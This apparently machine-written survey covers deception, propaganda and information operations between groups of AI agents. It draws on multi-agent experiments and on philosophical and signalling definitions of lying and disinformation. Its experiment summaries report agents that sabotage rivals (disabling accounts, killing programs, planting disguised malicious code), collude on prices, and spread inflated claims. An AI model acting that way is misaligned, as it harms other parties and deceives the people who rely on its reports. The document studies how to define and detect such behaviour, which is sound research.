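# Deception, Propaganda and Information Operations Between Societies of AI Agents: Definitions, Measurement and Detection

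## Societies of AI agents and why their messages are hard to judge

Deception, propaganda and information operations between societies of AI agents are attempts by one group of agents to mislead or weaken another through what it communicates. The subject is new and takes its vocabulary from the study of human politics and war. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which language models trade, negotiate, vote and post messages to one another in a software environment.

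The people running such an experiment can usually read every message, but reading a false message doesn't establish whether its sender lied. The agent may have lost the relevant fact from its memory, picked up another agent's mistake, or followed an order from the person who set it up. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how agents work.

### What an agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, with a memory, a goal, and tools or messages through which it can change something. Ordinary software runs the model repeatedly. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this loop in AI Village, a project in which the research initiative AI Digest runs 27 agents for eight hours a day. At the start of a session, the software gives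 the model a prompt with its name, its tools, its current goal, the recent chat and a memory file. The model reasons in writing and takes one action, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions, the agent writes what seems worth keeping into the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent writes a shorter version, and the next session starts from that.

An agent's knowledge at any moment is therefore the text in front of the model, together with whatever the model absorbed in training. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave each agent a memory stream, a running list in plain English of everything it had observed. The list soon outgrew the prompt, so the software scored every memory against the situation at hand:

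score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency, importance and relevance are each scaled to a range of 0 to 1. Recency decays with the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance starts as a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the event when recording it. Relevance measures how similar the memory's text is to the current situation. The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt.

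A fact can be in an agent's records but missing from its prompt when it speaks. In that case, the agent's silence about the fact is not evidence of concealment. Park and colleagues found that failing to retrieve memories and embellishing real ones were among their agents' most common errors.

An agent's words and actions can also differ because of how it is built. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera, gives the example of Abby, an agent that uses one call to the model for chatting and another for acting. When Bob asks her for a pickaxe, the chat call returns "Sure thing!" but the action call returns a decision to explore, and Bob goes off to mine as if he had the pickaxe. In the log, this looks exactly like a broken promise. Altera addressed the problem with a single module that makes each high-level decision and passes it on to both speech and action.

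### Messages, societies and rivals

Agents communicate mostly in text, by several routes. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), each agent rewrites a short opinion every round for its followers to read, without knowing who they are. Agents can also bargain through private messages. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players in a conquest game negotiate out of the others' sight, and their agreements are not binding. Trades and votes are actions, but other agents can also learn something about an agent from the price it sets or the vote it casts. Shared memory (a forum, a common document, a code repository) is the slowest route and perhaps the riskiest, because agents can keep drawing information from an entry long after its writer has moved on.

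*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a group of AI agents to count as a society. The members must have their own objectives, which they can pursue even against the system's; be subject to shared rules; make their own decisions; and be numerous enough, and interact for long enough, to produce patterns that no single member explains. By this standard, no agent society exists yet. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together do not qualify, because none has an aim apart from the common job. Trading algorithms with fixed strategies also do not qualify, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the society in that case consists of the firms that own them.

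That standard is too strict for judging the records that exist. A more useful, looser definition is that a society is a group of agents with lasting membership, shared resources or rules, and interests of its own. The point about the trading firms still holds under this definition. If every member of a group merely carries out its operator's plan, the operator is the one deceiving, and the agents are its tools.

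Rivalry between societies has no settled definition. A workable definition is that two societies are rivals when they have separate memberships and one can gain what the other would lose, such as a scarce resource, a trading partner or the loyalty of members. Messages must also be able to pass between them, because otherwise neither could mislead the other. Two societies that bid for the same supplier are rivals even if they aren't hostile, and most of what they do to each other will be ordinary competition.

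### From a town of 25 to the populations of 2026

In 2023, Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents running on the model then behind ChatGPT. In its best-known episode, they gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another agent a crush on a third. Over two days of game time, the agents spread the invitation through conversation, and five arrived at the right time. The model is several generations old, so Smallville is now of historical interest. It showed that information could spread through a population of agents without a script for each step.

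*Project Sid* applied the idea on a larger scale in the video game Minecraft. Its largest analysed run had 500 agents, with 200 in six towns and the rest in the countryside, and agents often moved between towns. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the server. Agents in different towns talked about different topics, such as ecology in one and pranks in another. The towns were arguably several societies in one world, but they were not in conflict, and the findings come from a single run.

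Moltbook, a social network that operates outside the laboratory, has a large population of AI agents that post, comment and vote. Their messages are hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the public traces do not show how much an agent's posts reflect its own decisions and how much they reflect a human owner's prompting. The traces also do not show the incentives behind each agent.

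The fullest account of the present state of AI agent societies is *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its experiments include several that bear on conflict between groups.

Agents can now divide up work over long periods. Anthropic gave 45 of them a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as much text and found roughly half its flaws in code outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Inside those areas, the two methods performed about equally relative to the amount of text they used.

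Agents can also act alike without coordinating. In one run, 30 agents started at once from the same model, and 18 of them gave a new branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Identical wording alone therefore does not prove a campaign.

AI agents differ a good deal by model in how easily they are deceived. Anthropic had an agent choose between options, such as travel routes, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so lies would eventually contradict truthful reports. In tests with higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Anthropic was testing its own models, and mixed populations may behave differently.

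### Agents as people and agents as themselves

Two different kinds of research are called simulation. In one, agents stand in for people. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes an election game in which players' bots tried to sway 4,000 simulated citizens over a four-week campaign. Each citizen had a 40-part profile that included age, job and opinions. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) presents a simulator for populations of one billion agents. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports on a commercial use, a London firm that builds personas of real investors to see how they might react to events in West Asia.

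In the other kind of research, the agents are themselves the senders and the targets. Anthropic's listener didn't represent anyone else, so if a scout misled it, the result was that an AI agent had been misled.

Whether a study models people or examines agents themselves determines what counts as an error. If agents are more gullible than people, that is a flaw in a model of a human election but a finding in a study of agents. Results from one kind of study also have limited application to the other, because designers who model people often hard-code part of the persuasion. In the election game, a probabilistic rule determines whether a citizen's internal state changes after an interaction. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, each agent has a set probability of reading a campaign message addressed to it. A measured swing in opinion then depends partly on those settings, which makes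 it weaker evidence of how an agent without them would respond to the same message.

### What the records show and what they leave open

In a simulated population, many agents run together in a software environment that records its true state and their messages. Unlike a student of human politics, an observer can check a claim about the grain store against the store itself, read every private message, and rerun the whole episode with one thing changed. *Project Sid* used reruns to study taxation. In a village of 25 taxpayers who could amend their constitution by vote, three influencers argued either for or against taxation. With anti-tax influencers present, the villagers voted to lower the rate, and in one run payments fell from 20% of their goods to 9%. When the researchers reran the village with the constitution frozen, payments did not change. The influencers therefore affected payments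 through the change in the law, which would have been hard to show with a single run.

An observer can often also read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, which *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats as a key advantage of experiments with language models. Sometimes this reasoning describes a deception openly. In one of Anthropic's tests (discussed below under unprompted behaviour), an agent planned to make its own program report itself as a rival's and called the trick "camouflage". But the reasoning is also text the model produced, and it may not give the real cause of the action.

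Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity that accompanied hostile responses. Strengthening it raised the rated hostility of the model's answers from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. This is evidence that an internal state affects the model's conduct, but it is far from showing that an agent believed a particular statement was false when it made it.

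The records do not settle questions of belief or intention. Park and colleagues warn in a footnote that describing agents as doing things is shorthand and implies no "genuine agency". Proxies for belief can also be weak. *Project Sid* counted an agent as a convert to a parody religion once it had used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", but a sceptic might use those words too.

Some messages from AI Village are harder to judge. Its agents pitched a benefits-screening tool to the charity Heifer International and got a polite, probably automated refusal. They recorded the reply in memory as "social proof" that the tool was useful, to be mentioned in later pitches. By the end of the campaign, Kozobarich reports, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. That message looks like a brazen lie on its own, but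 given its history, it may be a misreading that grew with each retelling. The log doesn't show any point at which an agent set out to deceive.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see a hidden signal where there is none. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, DeepSeek mistook the untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a hidden signal, and the other agents voted GPT-5 out.

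### Instructed and unprompted behaviour

How to interpret an agent's behaviour depends largely on whether it was instructed, meaning that someone told the agent to do it, or unprompted. The parody religion in *Project Sid* spread from 20 priests whose prompts gave them a strong motive to convert others. That run is evidence of how a doctrine spreads, but not that agents start preaching unprompted.

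In Anthropic's clearest case of unprompted hostility, it told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that killed competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. The experimenters had given the agents incompatible goals, but the agents chose these methods themselves. Outcomes varied widely by model. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of Mythos 5's conflicts ended in a truce, while most of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents' conflicts ended by force or never ended.

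A pricing game shows the same mixture. Anthropic told each seller to maximise its own profit, and the sellers colluded on their own initiative. They agreed on price floors by the third round when they had a private channel, and otherwise matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Sorting an agent's conduct into these two categories requires reading everything that reached the agent, including its persona and old notes. In Smallville, a user could speak to an agent as its "inner voice". One user told the shopkeeper John to run for office against Sam, and John went home and told his family he was running. Someone who read only the town's conversations would have attributed the idea to John. Outside observers of Moltbook are always in roughly this position.

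### Two societies against each other

A limited search of papers and news reports in late 2026 found no experiment that sets two whole agent societies against each other. Even Emergence World, which ran several agent societies in May 2026, kept them in parallel worlds.

The closest study, by Abdurahman and colleagues, split a town of 25 agents into two groups and, over three simulated days, repeatedly gave each agent statements that the other group did or did not threaten it. Statements about threats to safety and resources raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as statements about threats to values and traditions (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 in their statistical model). Friendly contact between the groups, which arose without prompting, lowered the rate of hostile acts. But the agents stood in for people, they shared one town, and the experimenters planted the beliefs. The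 planted statements resemble what a successful propaganda campaign would leave behind, but the study did not test whether a rival society could have instilled the same beliefs by sending messages.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind lacks something different. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) has teams compete in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. Competition between teams raised cooperation mainly within them, which suggests something about loyalty but little about persuasion. Messages matter a great deal in the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues and in the contest over resources in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), but the players are individuals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) belongs to a line of work in which models act as nations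 in a crisis. A single agent represents each country, so an enemy has no public to divide.

Studies of campaigns inside one population include a public. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* can split that public into two blocks, with separate settings for how often agents follow others in their own block and in the other one, which creates something like a border. But the blocks are only audiences, with no treasury or government to lose. AI Village and Moltbook have the lasting membership that most of the games lack, but neither has a declared rival or a second run without the suspected campaign for comparison.

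## When a statement by an agent counts as deception

Suppose one society of agents tells its neighbours that its grain store is empty when it is full. Whether this is deception depends on the definition. Philosophers and logicians look for an intention to create a false belief. Biologists and signalling theorists look for a misleading signal that benefits the sender. A more recent account, written with AI systems in mind, also requires intention but infers it from what the agent would do in altered circumstances. The accounts mostly agree about plain, successful lies but differ over silence, mistakes that happen to benefit the speaker, and claims that nobody set out to make false, such as the AI Village agents' claim about the charity Heifer.

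### Intending a false belief

Lying and deceiving are separate acts. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. A lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but they find the comrade there. The prisoner lied, although he didn't deceive them about the hiding place. To identify a lie, a judge therefore needs to know what the speaker believed, as well as whether the message matches the true state of the store.

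Deceiving requires success, so a lie that the hearer sees through is still a lie but deceives no one. An agent can also deceive without making a statement, as when a householder deceives a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday.

On the simplest definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson's broader definition also covers a speaker who merely lacks the belief that the statement is true, such as a man who assures a friend that a bridge is safe when he has no idea of its condition. Other definitions include sustaining a false belief, making someone lose a true one, or knowingly letting these things happen. The broadest, from Chisholm and Feehan, does not require intention.

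One proposal narrows the definition by requiring the deceiver to cause the false belief through evidence, so causing it by brain surgery would not count. This requirement is hard to apply to agents that keep a memory file, because rewriting a rival's file resembles both surgery and forging a letter. It seems better to count rewriting the file as deception, since the rival relies on it as evidence of what happened.

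Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, express such conditions in a logic with operators for belief (B), intention (I) and communication (C). A speaker *a* lies to a hearer *b* about a statement *p* when

C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p

In words, *a* communicates *p* to *b*, believes that *p* is false, and intends *b* to believe *p*. Changing these conditions gives three other kinds of dishonesty, including "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without caring whether what one says is true.

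| | Speaker communicates | Speaker believes | Speaker intends the hearer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | p | p is false | believe p |
| Bullshit | p | neither p nor its opposite | (no intention required) |
| Withholding information | nothing that conveys p | p is true | not believe p |
| Half-truth | p | p is true, but a further claim q, which p will suggest, is false | believe both p and q |

If a speaker communicates a statement and intends the hearer to believe it, the statement must be sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. Evidence from logs that an agent didn't believe its own statement is therefore not enough to establish that it lied, because the agent may not have known the truth.

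Sakama and colleagues leave deception outside this logic, because the condition that a deception succeeds requires a way to express causes and effects. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, checked other logicians' definitions of deception against a list of philosophical conditions. None of the definitions in modal logic, the family that includes this logic, met every condition, and the best three each missed one. However, one condition on the list, that the deceiver must address the victim, is doubtful for rival societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an eavesdropper can also be deceived, as when two criminals who know the FBI is listening mention a false pick-up time. A society that suspected a spy on its forum could deceive the spy in the same way.

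Logicians have also studied how a lie affects its hearer. *Editors' Review and Introduction*, by van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge, surveys research on lying in seven fields, including logic. *Dynamics of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, 2014) distinguishes credulous hearers, who believe whatever they hear even if it contradicts what they already believe, from sceptical hearers, who accept only what is consistent with their beliefs. A third kind of hearer revises old beliefs to make room for the new claim. The same lie can therefore deceive some agents and not others.

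Some philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive, as Fallis notes in *Lying and Deception* (2010). One of their examples is a guilty witness who denies everything while knowing nobody will believe it. Such cases matter little here, because a denial that convinces nobody doesn't mislead a rival.

### Signals that mislead and pay

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception without supposing that a firefly intends anyone to hold a false belief. The philosopher Brian Skyrms follows them in *Signals* (2010), where he measures the information a signal carries by how far it changes the probability of each state of the world:

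information about a state = log₂ [ P(state given the signal) / P(state) ]

A signal carries misinformation if it makes the true state less probable or a false one more probable. It is deceptive if the sender also sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. To apply this definition, a judge needs to know how often the sender sends the signal in each state of the world, and who gains when the receiver acts on it. The records of a simulated population can supply both, but they must cover many occasions, since a single signal doesn't reveal a sender's habits.

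Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt the signalling account to AI systems. They define a signal as deceptive when the receiver's resulting belief does not match the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition avoids attributing intentions to models, as they intend, but it still refers to the sender's belief. Skyrms's version compares the signal with the state of the world, which is easier to check when the software has recorded that state.

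A sender can benefit from a false statement it made by mistake, so Chen and colleagues look for three further signs before they treat a false output as strategic. The output should become more likely when the sender gains more from it, and it should recur in similar contexts. Controlled interventions should also show that it changes what the receiver believes and does, to the sender's benefit.

### Belief and intention inferred from behaviour

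Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), define deception using causal games, which are diagrams of which facts and decisions influence which others, together with each agent's payoffs. On their account, a sender deceives a target when it intentionally causes the target to believe something false that the sender does not itself believe. This is close to Carson's definition but adds definitions of belief and intention based on behaviour.

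On this account, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. For example, suppose raiders would attack a store if they saw it was full and stay away if they saw it was empty. If they stay away, they count as believing it is empty.

An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is part of its reason for acting. This is the case if some other action would have served the agent just as well had the outcome been certain anyway. For example, a sender that said "empty" only to keep the raiders at home would have had no reason to say it if they were going to stay there regardless.

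These are questions about what would have happened, so a judge needs reruns with one thing changed. That is feasible in a simulated population, although one rerun proves little because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. An agent's payoffs are harder to establish, because its prompt may give it one goal while its training has given it other tendencies. The definition also implies that an agent has no belief about the store unless it has a decision to make that depends on the store.

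### The empty store

A small example with numbers shows how the accounts can disagree. A store is empty with probability 0.2. Its owner says "empty" whenever it is empty and also half the time when it is full. Otherwise the owner says "full". The message "empty" therefore occurs with probability 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, and a listener who knows these habits should conclude that

P(empty given "empty") = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33

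The message has raised the listener's belief that the store is empty from 0.2 to 0.33. If the store is full, the listener's belief in the truth has fallen from 0.8 to 0.67. By Skyrms's measure, the message carries about −0.26 bits of information about the true state.

Whether this matters depends on what the listener can do. Suppose the listener is a rival that can raid the store, winning grain worth 4 if the store is full and nothing if it is empty. If a raid uses resources worth 3, it is worth making before the message arrives (0.8 × 4 − 3 = 0.2) but not afterwards (0.67 × 4 − 3 ≈ −0.33). If a raid uses resources worth only 2, it is worth making both before and after the message. A credulous rival, which fully believes the message "empty", does not raid in either case.

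The table shows how each account classifies a case where the owner knows the store is full but says "empty" to keep raiders away.

| | Informed rival, raid costs 3 | Informed rival, raid costs 2 | Credulous rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, traditional definition | Yes, if the owner means the rival to believe "empty" | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Deception, traditional definition | No: the rival still thinks the store is probably full | No, for the same reason | Yes |
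| Skyrms | Yes | Misinformation, but the owner gains nothing | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues | Yes: the rival acts as if it had seen an empty store | No: the rival attacks anyway | Yes |

The first column is difficult for the philosophical account because the rival has lost grain to a false message without coming to believe it in the ordinary sense. A defender of that account could reply that the rival used to believe "full" and now doesn't, and that making someone lose a true belief is deception. But that requires a threshold for belief somewhere between 0.67 and 0.8, and the philosophical definition provides no basis for choosing one. The causal-game account handles this case better because it derives the threshold from the rival's own costs.

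The example also raises a problem for Skyrms's condition that the receiver must lose. Suppose each raid subtracts 3 from the rival's payoff. A rival that ignored all messages would always attack and gain 0.2 on average. If it listens to this half-honest owner, it attacks only after hearing "full", which happens with probability 0.4 and yields 1 each time, so its average gain is 0.4. With a fully honest owner it would gain 0.8. The rival therefore does better by listening to a known liar than by ignoring it, but worse than it would with an honest owner. The comparison with an honest owner is the right measure of the harm done by the lying, while the comparison with ignoring messages explains why the rival keeps listening. The owner could say "empty" on up to three quarters of the occasions when the store is full before this rival had reason to disregard the message.

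On a day when the store is empty, the same message raises the informed rival's belief that it is empty from 0.2 to 0.33. That belief is still far from the owner's, and the rival stays at home. If the owner benefits by avoiding a raid, this true statement satisfies all three conditions in Chen and colleagues' definition, read literally. The definition also needs Skyrms's requirement that the signal push the receiver away from the truth.

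### Half-truths, silence, bluffs and mistakes

A search for false statements will miss misleading truths. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. It is not a lie on the traditional definition, but if John concludes, as she intended, that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him. An agent could do the same by announcing that no raiders left today when they left yesterday. The judge then has to work out what the listener was likely to infer, which requires knowing what the listener already believed.

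Silence is harder to classify. The encyclopedia notes the objection that hiding a fact merely keeps someone ignorant, and ignorance is not false belief. In the formula of Sakama and colleagues, an agent withholds information only if it knows the fact and intends the other agent not to believe it. They add that withholding is considered immoral when there is a clear expectation, promise or duty to inform, but their logic cannot express any of these. Rival societies often have no such duty to each other, so a society that says nothing about its reserves is usually just keeping a secret. The case changes if it has agreed to report them, or if it reports every week except when the store is full. Its silence is then a signal, and Skyrms's method can be applied to it. In either case, the judge must first check that the fact was in the agent's prompt.

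The word "bluff" has several meanings. Chen and colleagues use it for exaggerating one's knowledge, resources or confidence, as in poker. Van Ditmarsch uses it for something close to what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit. It can also describe a negotiator saying "That is the highest I can go" when it isn't. On Carson's account this may not be a lie, because in some negotiations neither side is guaranteeing the truth of such remarks. This defence depends on both sides knowing the convention. Two trading societies that have bargained for months may share it, while a newcomer may take the figure literally. On the signalling account, the statement is deceptive if it misleads the other side and the negotiator systematically profits at their expense, even if the convention permits it.

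A broken promise is deceptive only if the agent misrepresented its plans when it made the promise, for example by promising a truce while planning an attack. An agent that means the promise but later changes its mind has broken an agreement, which may be just as harmful but is not deception. If separate model calls produce an agent's speech and its actions, as with the Minecraft agent Abby, the agent may have had no single plan to misrepresent. On the signalling account, deception depends on whether the agent's promises regularly win concessions that it then fails to reciprocate.

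The families differ most on honest error. On the intentional accounts, an agent that passes on a false report it believes has neither lied nor deceived. Chen and colleagues would agree about an isolated mistake, but would count mistakes as deception if they reliably favour the sender and grow more frequent as the benefit increases. The Heifer claim falls between these cases. The agents were probably not lying, but a process that rewrites notes to help the next pitch could produce useful falsehoods indefinitely without any agent intending one. To find out whether this was happening, the judge would have to check whether rewriting distorts unhelpful facts as often as helpful ones.

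Language models also invent things they have no stake in, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. This may be bullshit in Sakama and colleagues' terms, since the model may have no belief about whether the book exists. Under Carson's looser definition, it is deception if the model intended someone to believe it. The signalling account excludes it unless it brings a systematic gain. A practical test is to vary the gain. If an agent invents trade figures equally often whether they help its society, hurt it or make no difference, carelessness is a better explanation than deception.

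### Whether a language model can believe or intend anything

All of this assumes that an agent has something like beliefs and aims. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) raises an influential objection. It argues that a conversational model is best understood as playing a character, because it was trained to continue text of every kind. The same model can continue a scene as an honest storekeeper or as a swindler. When the swindler says the store is empty, the character may be lying, but it doesn't follow that the model believes the store is full, just as an actor playing the swindler needn't believe it.

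The traditional definition of lying is also hard to apply to agents because it is about persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker cannot lie to a robot, goldfish or dog that the speaker regards as a non-person. Deception, by contrast, can apply to anything capable of having beliefs. Sakama and colleagues use "agent" to cover robots and computer programs, which makes the formulas usable but doesn't show that such agents have beliefs.

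One reply is to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. An agent that tells its neighbours the store is empty, but keeps drawing grain from it and posts guards at the door, is treating the store as full. Ward and colleagues turn this observation into a test. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) defines the listener's beliefs in a similar way, as probabilities about what kind of opponent it faces, which it updates as it watches the opponent act. A manipulator that can predict those updates can choose actions to steer them. Neither approach needs a claim about consciousness. But behaviour often fits several beliefs. The agent may be guarding the store out of habit, or because it misread a note.

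Checking for consistency across contexts helps rule out these alternatives. The judge can put the same question to the agent as an ally, as a rival and as a neutral auditor, varying the wording and the stakes. If the agent always tells allies "full" and rivals "empty", ignorance doesn't explain the difference. If its answers vary without a pattern, there may be no stable belief to attribute to it. Consistency doesn't refute the role-play view, since a good actor is consistent too. But an agent in a society has a lasting memory and controls real resources within its world. If a model plays a deceitful storekeeper for a hundred rounds and its neighbours go hungry as a result, it makes little difference to them that the model was playing a part.

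Whether an agent's behavior comes from its prompt or its training matters more for predicting what it will do later. A role set by a single line in the prompt may disappear when someone deletes that line, whereas a tendency from training may reappear under many prompts.

The signalling account avoids most of the objection by looking at effects, but it loses some information. A swindler and a mistaken optimist can, for a time, produce the same record of falsehoods that benefit them. They will behave differently once honesty benefits them more, so a judge who wants to predict an agent's behaviour still needs some account of its aims. The most useful working definition therefore draws on both traditions. Deception is causing or sustaining a false belief in another agent, either on purpose or because doing so benefits the deceiver. The behavioural tests can support a claim of purpose, while a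 claim of benefit requires evidence that the falsehood depends on the gain. The judge should state which of the two claims the evidence supports.

### Lies told on instruction

If an operator orders an agent to say "empty", the statement may deceive the neighbours just as thoroughly, but the deception comes from the operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can lie through something that isn't a person, for example by typing false answers into a cash machine and so lying to the bank. An operator who dictates a false sentence to an agent does much the same. The intention test of Ward and colleagues also suggests this. If the agent would have repeated the sentence even when the raiders were certain to stay at home, it was carrying out an order, and it was the operator who aimed to mislead them.

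Operators often give an agent a goal instead of a script. If the goal is to keep raiders away, one agent might build a wall and another might falsely report a plague. The second agent chose to deceive, and the behavioural tests would attribute that intention to it. The operator is still responsible for the goal, and also for the lie if it was foreseeable. Choosing deception when other methods were available also reveals more about an agent than following a script does.

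The philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses people in a totalitarian state who recite official falsehoods to others who know they are false. She suggests that these may not be genuine lies, since everyone understands that the state requires people to say them. An agent ordered to say something false could use the same excuse only if its listeners knew about the order, and a rival society usually would not.

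In a society of agents, the agent that makes a statement may not be the one that knows whether it is true. A leader that knows the store is full can tell a messenger that it is empty, and the messenger will repeat this to the neighbours in good faith. The leader, not the messenger, has then lied, and if the neighbours believe the report, the leader has deceived them too. A judge who examined only the messages between the societies would see an honest mistake, so detecting the lie requires tracing the claim back to the member that knew the truth.

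## When messages amount to disinformation, propaganda or an information operation

Suppose a leader knows the grain store is full and sends out a messenger, who doesn't know this, to say it isn't. The leader has already involved a second agent in the lie. The leader might also have five agents pose as passing traders and repeat the story in five markets. A judge could classify every statement correctly and still miss the main fact, that they were all part of one plan.

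The terms "disinformation", "propaganda" and "information operation" come from different fields. Philosophers and information scientists have argued mostly about disinformation, and communication scholars about propaganda. Soldiers, diplomats and social media companies needed terms for operations they could run or stop, and their definitions depend less on whether a message is true.

### Information whose function is to mislead

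Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, defines disinformation as "misleading information that has the function of misleading someone". He counts as information any content that represents the world as being a certain way, whether truly or falsely. Before D-Day, the Allies sent fake radio messages and built rubber tanks to make the Germans expect a landing at Calais. The radio messages were disinformation, but the tanks were only deception because they represented nothing in this sense. Similarly, a society of agents that posts a false inventory on a shared forum is spreading disinformation, while one that builds a dummy granary is only practising deception.

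Content is misleading if it is likely to create false beliefs, even if it fails to deceive anyone on a particular occasion. The requirement that the content have the function of misleading excludes content that misleads by accident. A thing can have a function because someone designed it for that purpose, like a chair, or because its effects keep it in existence, like a heart. Lies are designed to mislead. Some birds and squirrels give alarm calls when no predator is near, about 10 to 15% of the time, and eat the food that the others abandon. These calls have the function of misleading even if the animal doesn't plan to deceive, because the food it gains keeps the habit going. Fallis treats some conspiracy theories the same way. The people running a website may believe the false stories they publish, but those stories attract the readers who keep the site running.

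This definition covers some true statements, such as Saint Athanasius's answer, "Not far away," when pursuers who didn't recognise him asked where the traitor Athanasius was. It also covers a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise. Its makers built it to teach people to spot false pages and didn't want to mislead anyone, but the page had to be misleading for the lesson to work. The definition excludes honest mistakes, satire and lies too implausible to fool anybody.

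Because a message's function depends on its history, one of two identical messages in a log can count as disinformation while the other does not. Whether a message counts can also change after it is sent. If a society posts an ambiguous harvest report, sees that its neighbours have misread it, and doesn't correct them when it could, Fallis would no longer call their error an accident.

### Doubt without false belief

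Harris (2023) objects in *Beyond Belief* that this definition, though broad, leaves out campaigns that aim to confuse people. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian outlets blamed Ukrainian jets acting on American instructions and also claimed that NATO had targeted Vladimir Putin's plane. The stories contradicted one another, so they were a poor way to make people believe any one of them, but they could still make people give up on finding out what had happened.

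A small calculation shows how this could damage a society of agents. Suppose its members think a raid is as likely as not, and its scouts' reports are right nine times out of ten. A scout's warning raises the probability of a raid from 0.5 to 0.9. A rival now sends equally many forged reports in the scouts' names, choosing "raid" or "no raid" by tossing a coin. If the members know about the forgeries but can't tell them apart from real reports, any one report is right with probability

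(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7

and a warning raises the probability of a raid only to 0.7. A society that calls out its guards at 0.8 will now ignore a single warning, including a genuine one. The forgeries favour neither story, and half of them are true.

According to El Mawas, in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content* (2025), Fallis's 2015 paper already allows for such cases, because it also amends the definition to include content likely to prevent true beliefs. This amendment does not meet Harris's further objection that some disinformation may aim to steer behaviour through mental states below the level of belief, without changing the audience's opinions.

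Harris is stricter than Fallis about intention. He thinks false stories are misinformation rather than disinformation if nobody spreads them to manipulate people, and that whether a bot network produces disinformation depends on what its creators intended. That seems right for bots that post from a script, but it is less convincing for agents that make their own plans, since their operator may have asked them only to make a profit. In that case the relevant intention is the planning agent's, which can be inferred from its behaviour.

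### Content that generates ignorance

The philosopher Mona Simion drops both intention and function. On her account, content is disinformation in a given context if it has "a disposition to generate or increase ignorance" there under normal conditions. It can do this by causing a false belief, by undermining the justification for a true one, by lowering justified confidence, by making remote possibilities seem pressing, or by implying something false while stating a truth. For a true claim *p* and a message *r*, her account can be put as a comparison:

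P(p given r) < P(p)

The probabilities are based on the evidence available to the audience. In the earlier example of the half-honest storekeeper, the message "empty" lowered a rival's probability that the store was full from 0.8 to 0.67. On days when the store is full, this message is disinformation for that rival, regardless of what the storekeeper intended or whether the storekeeper benefited.

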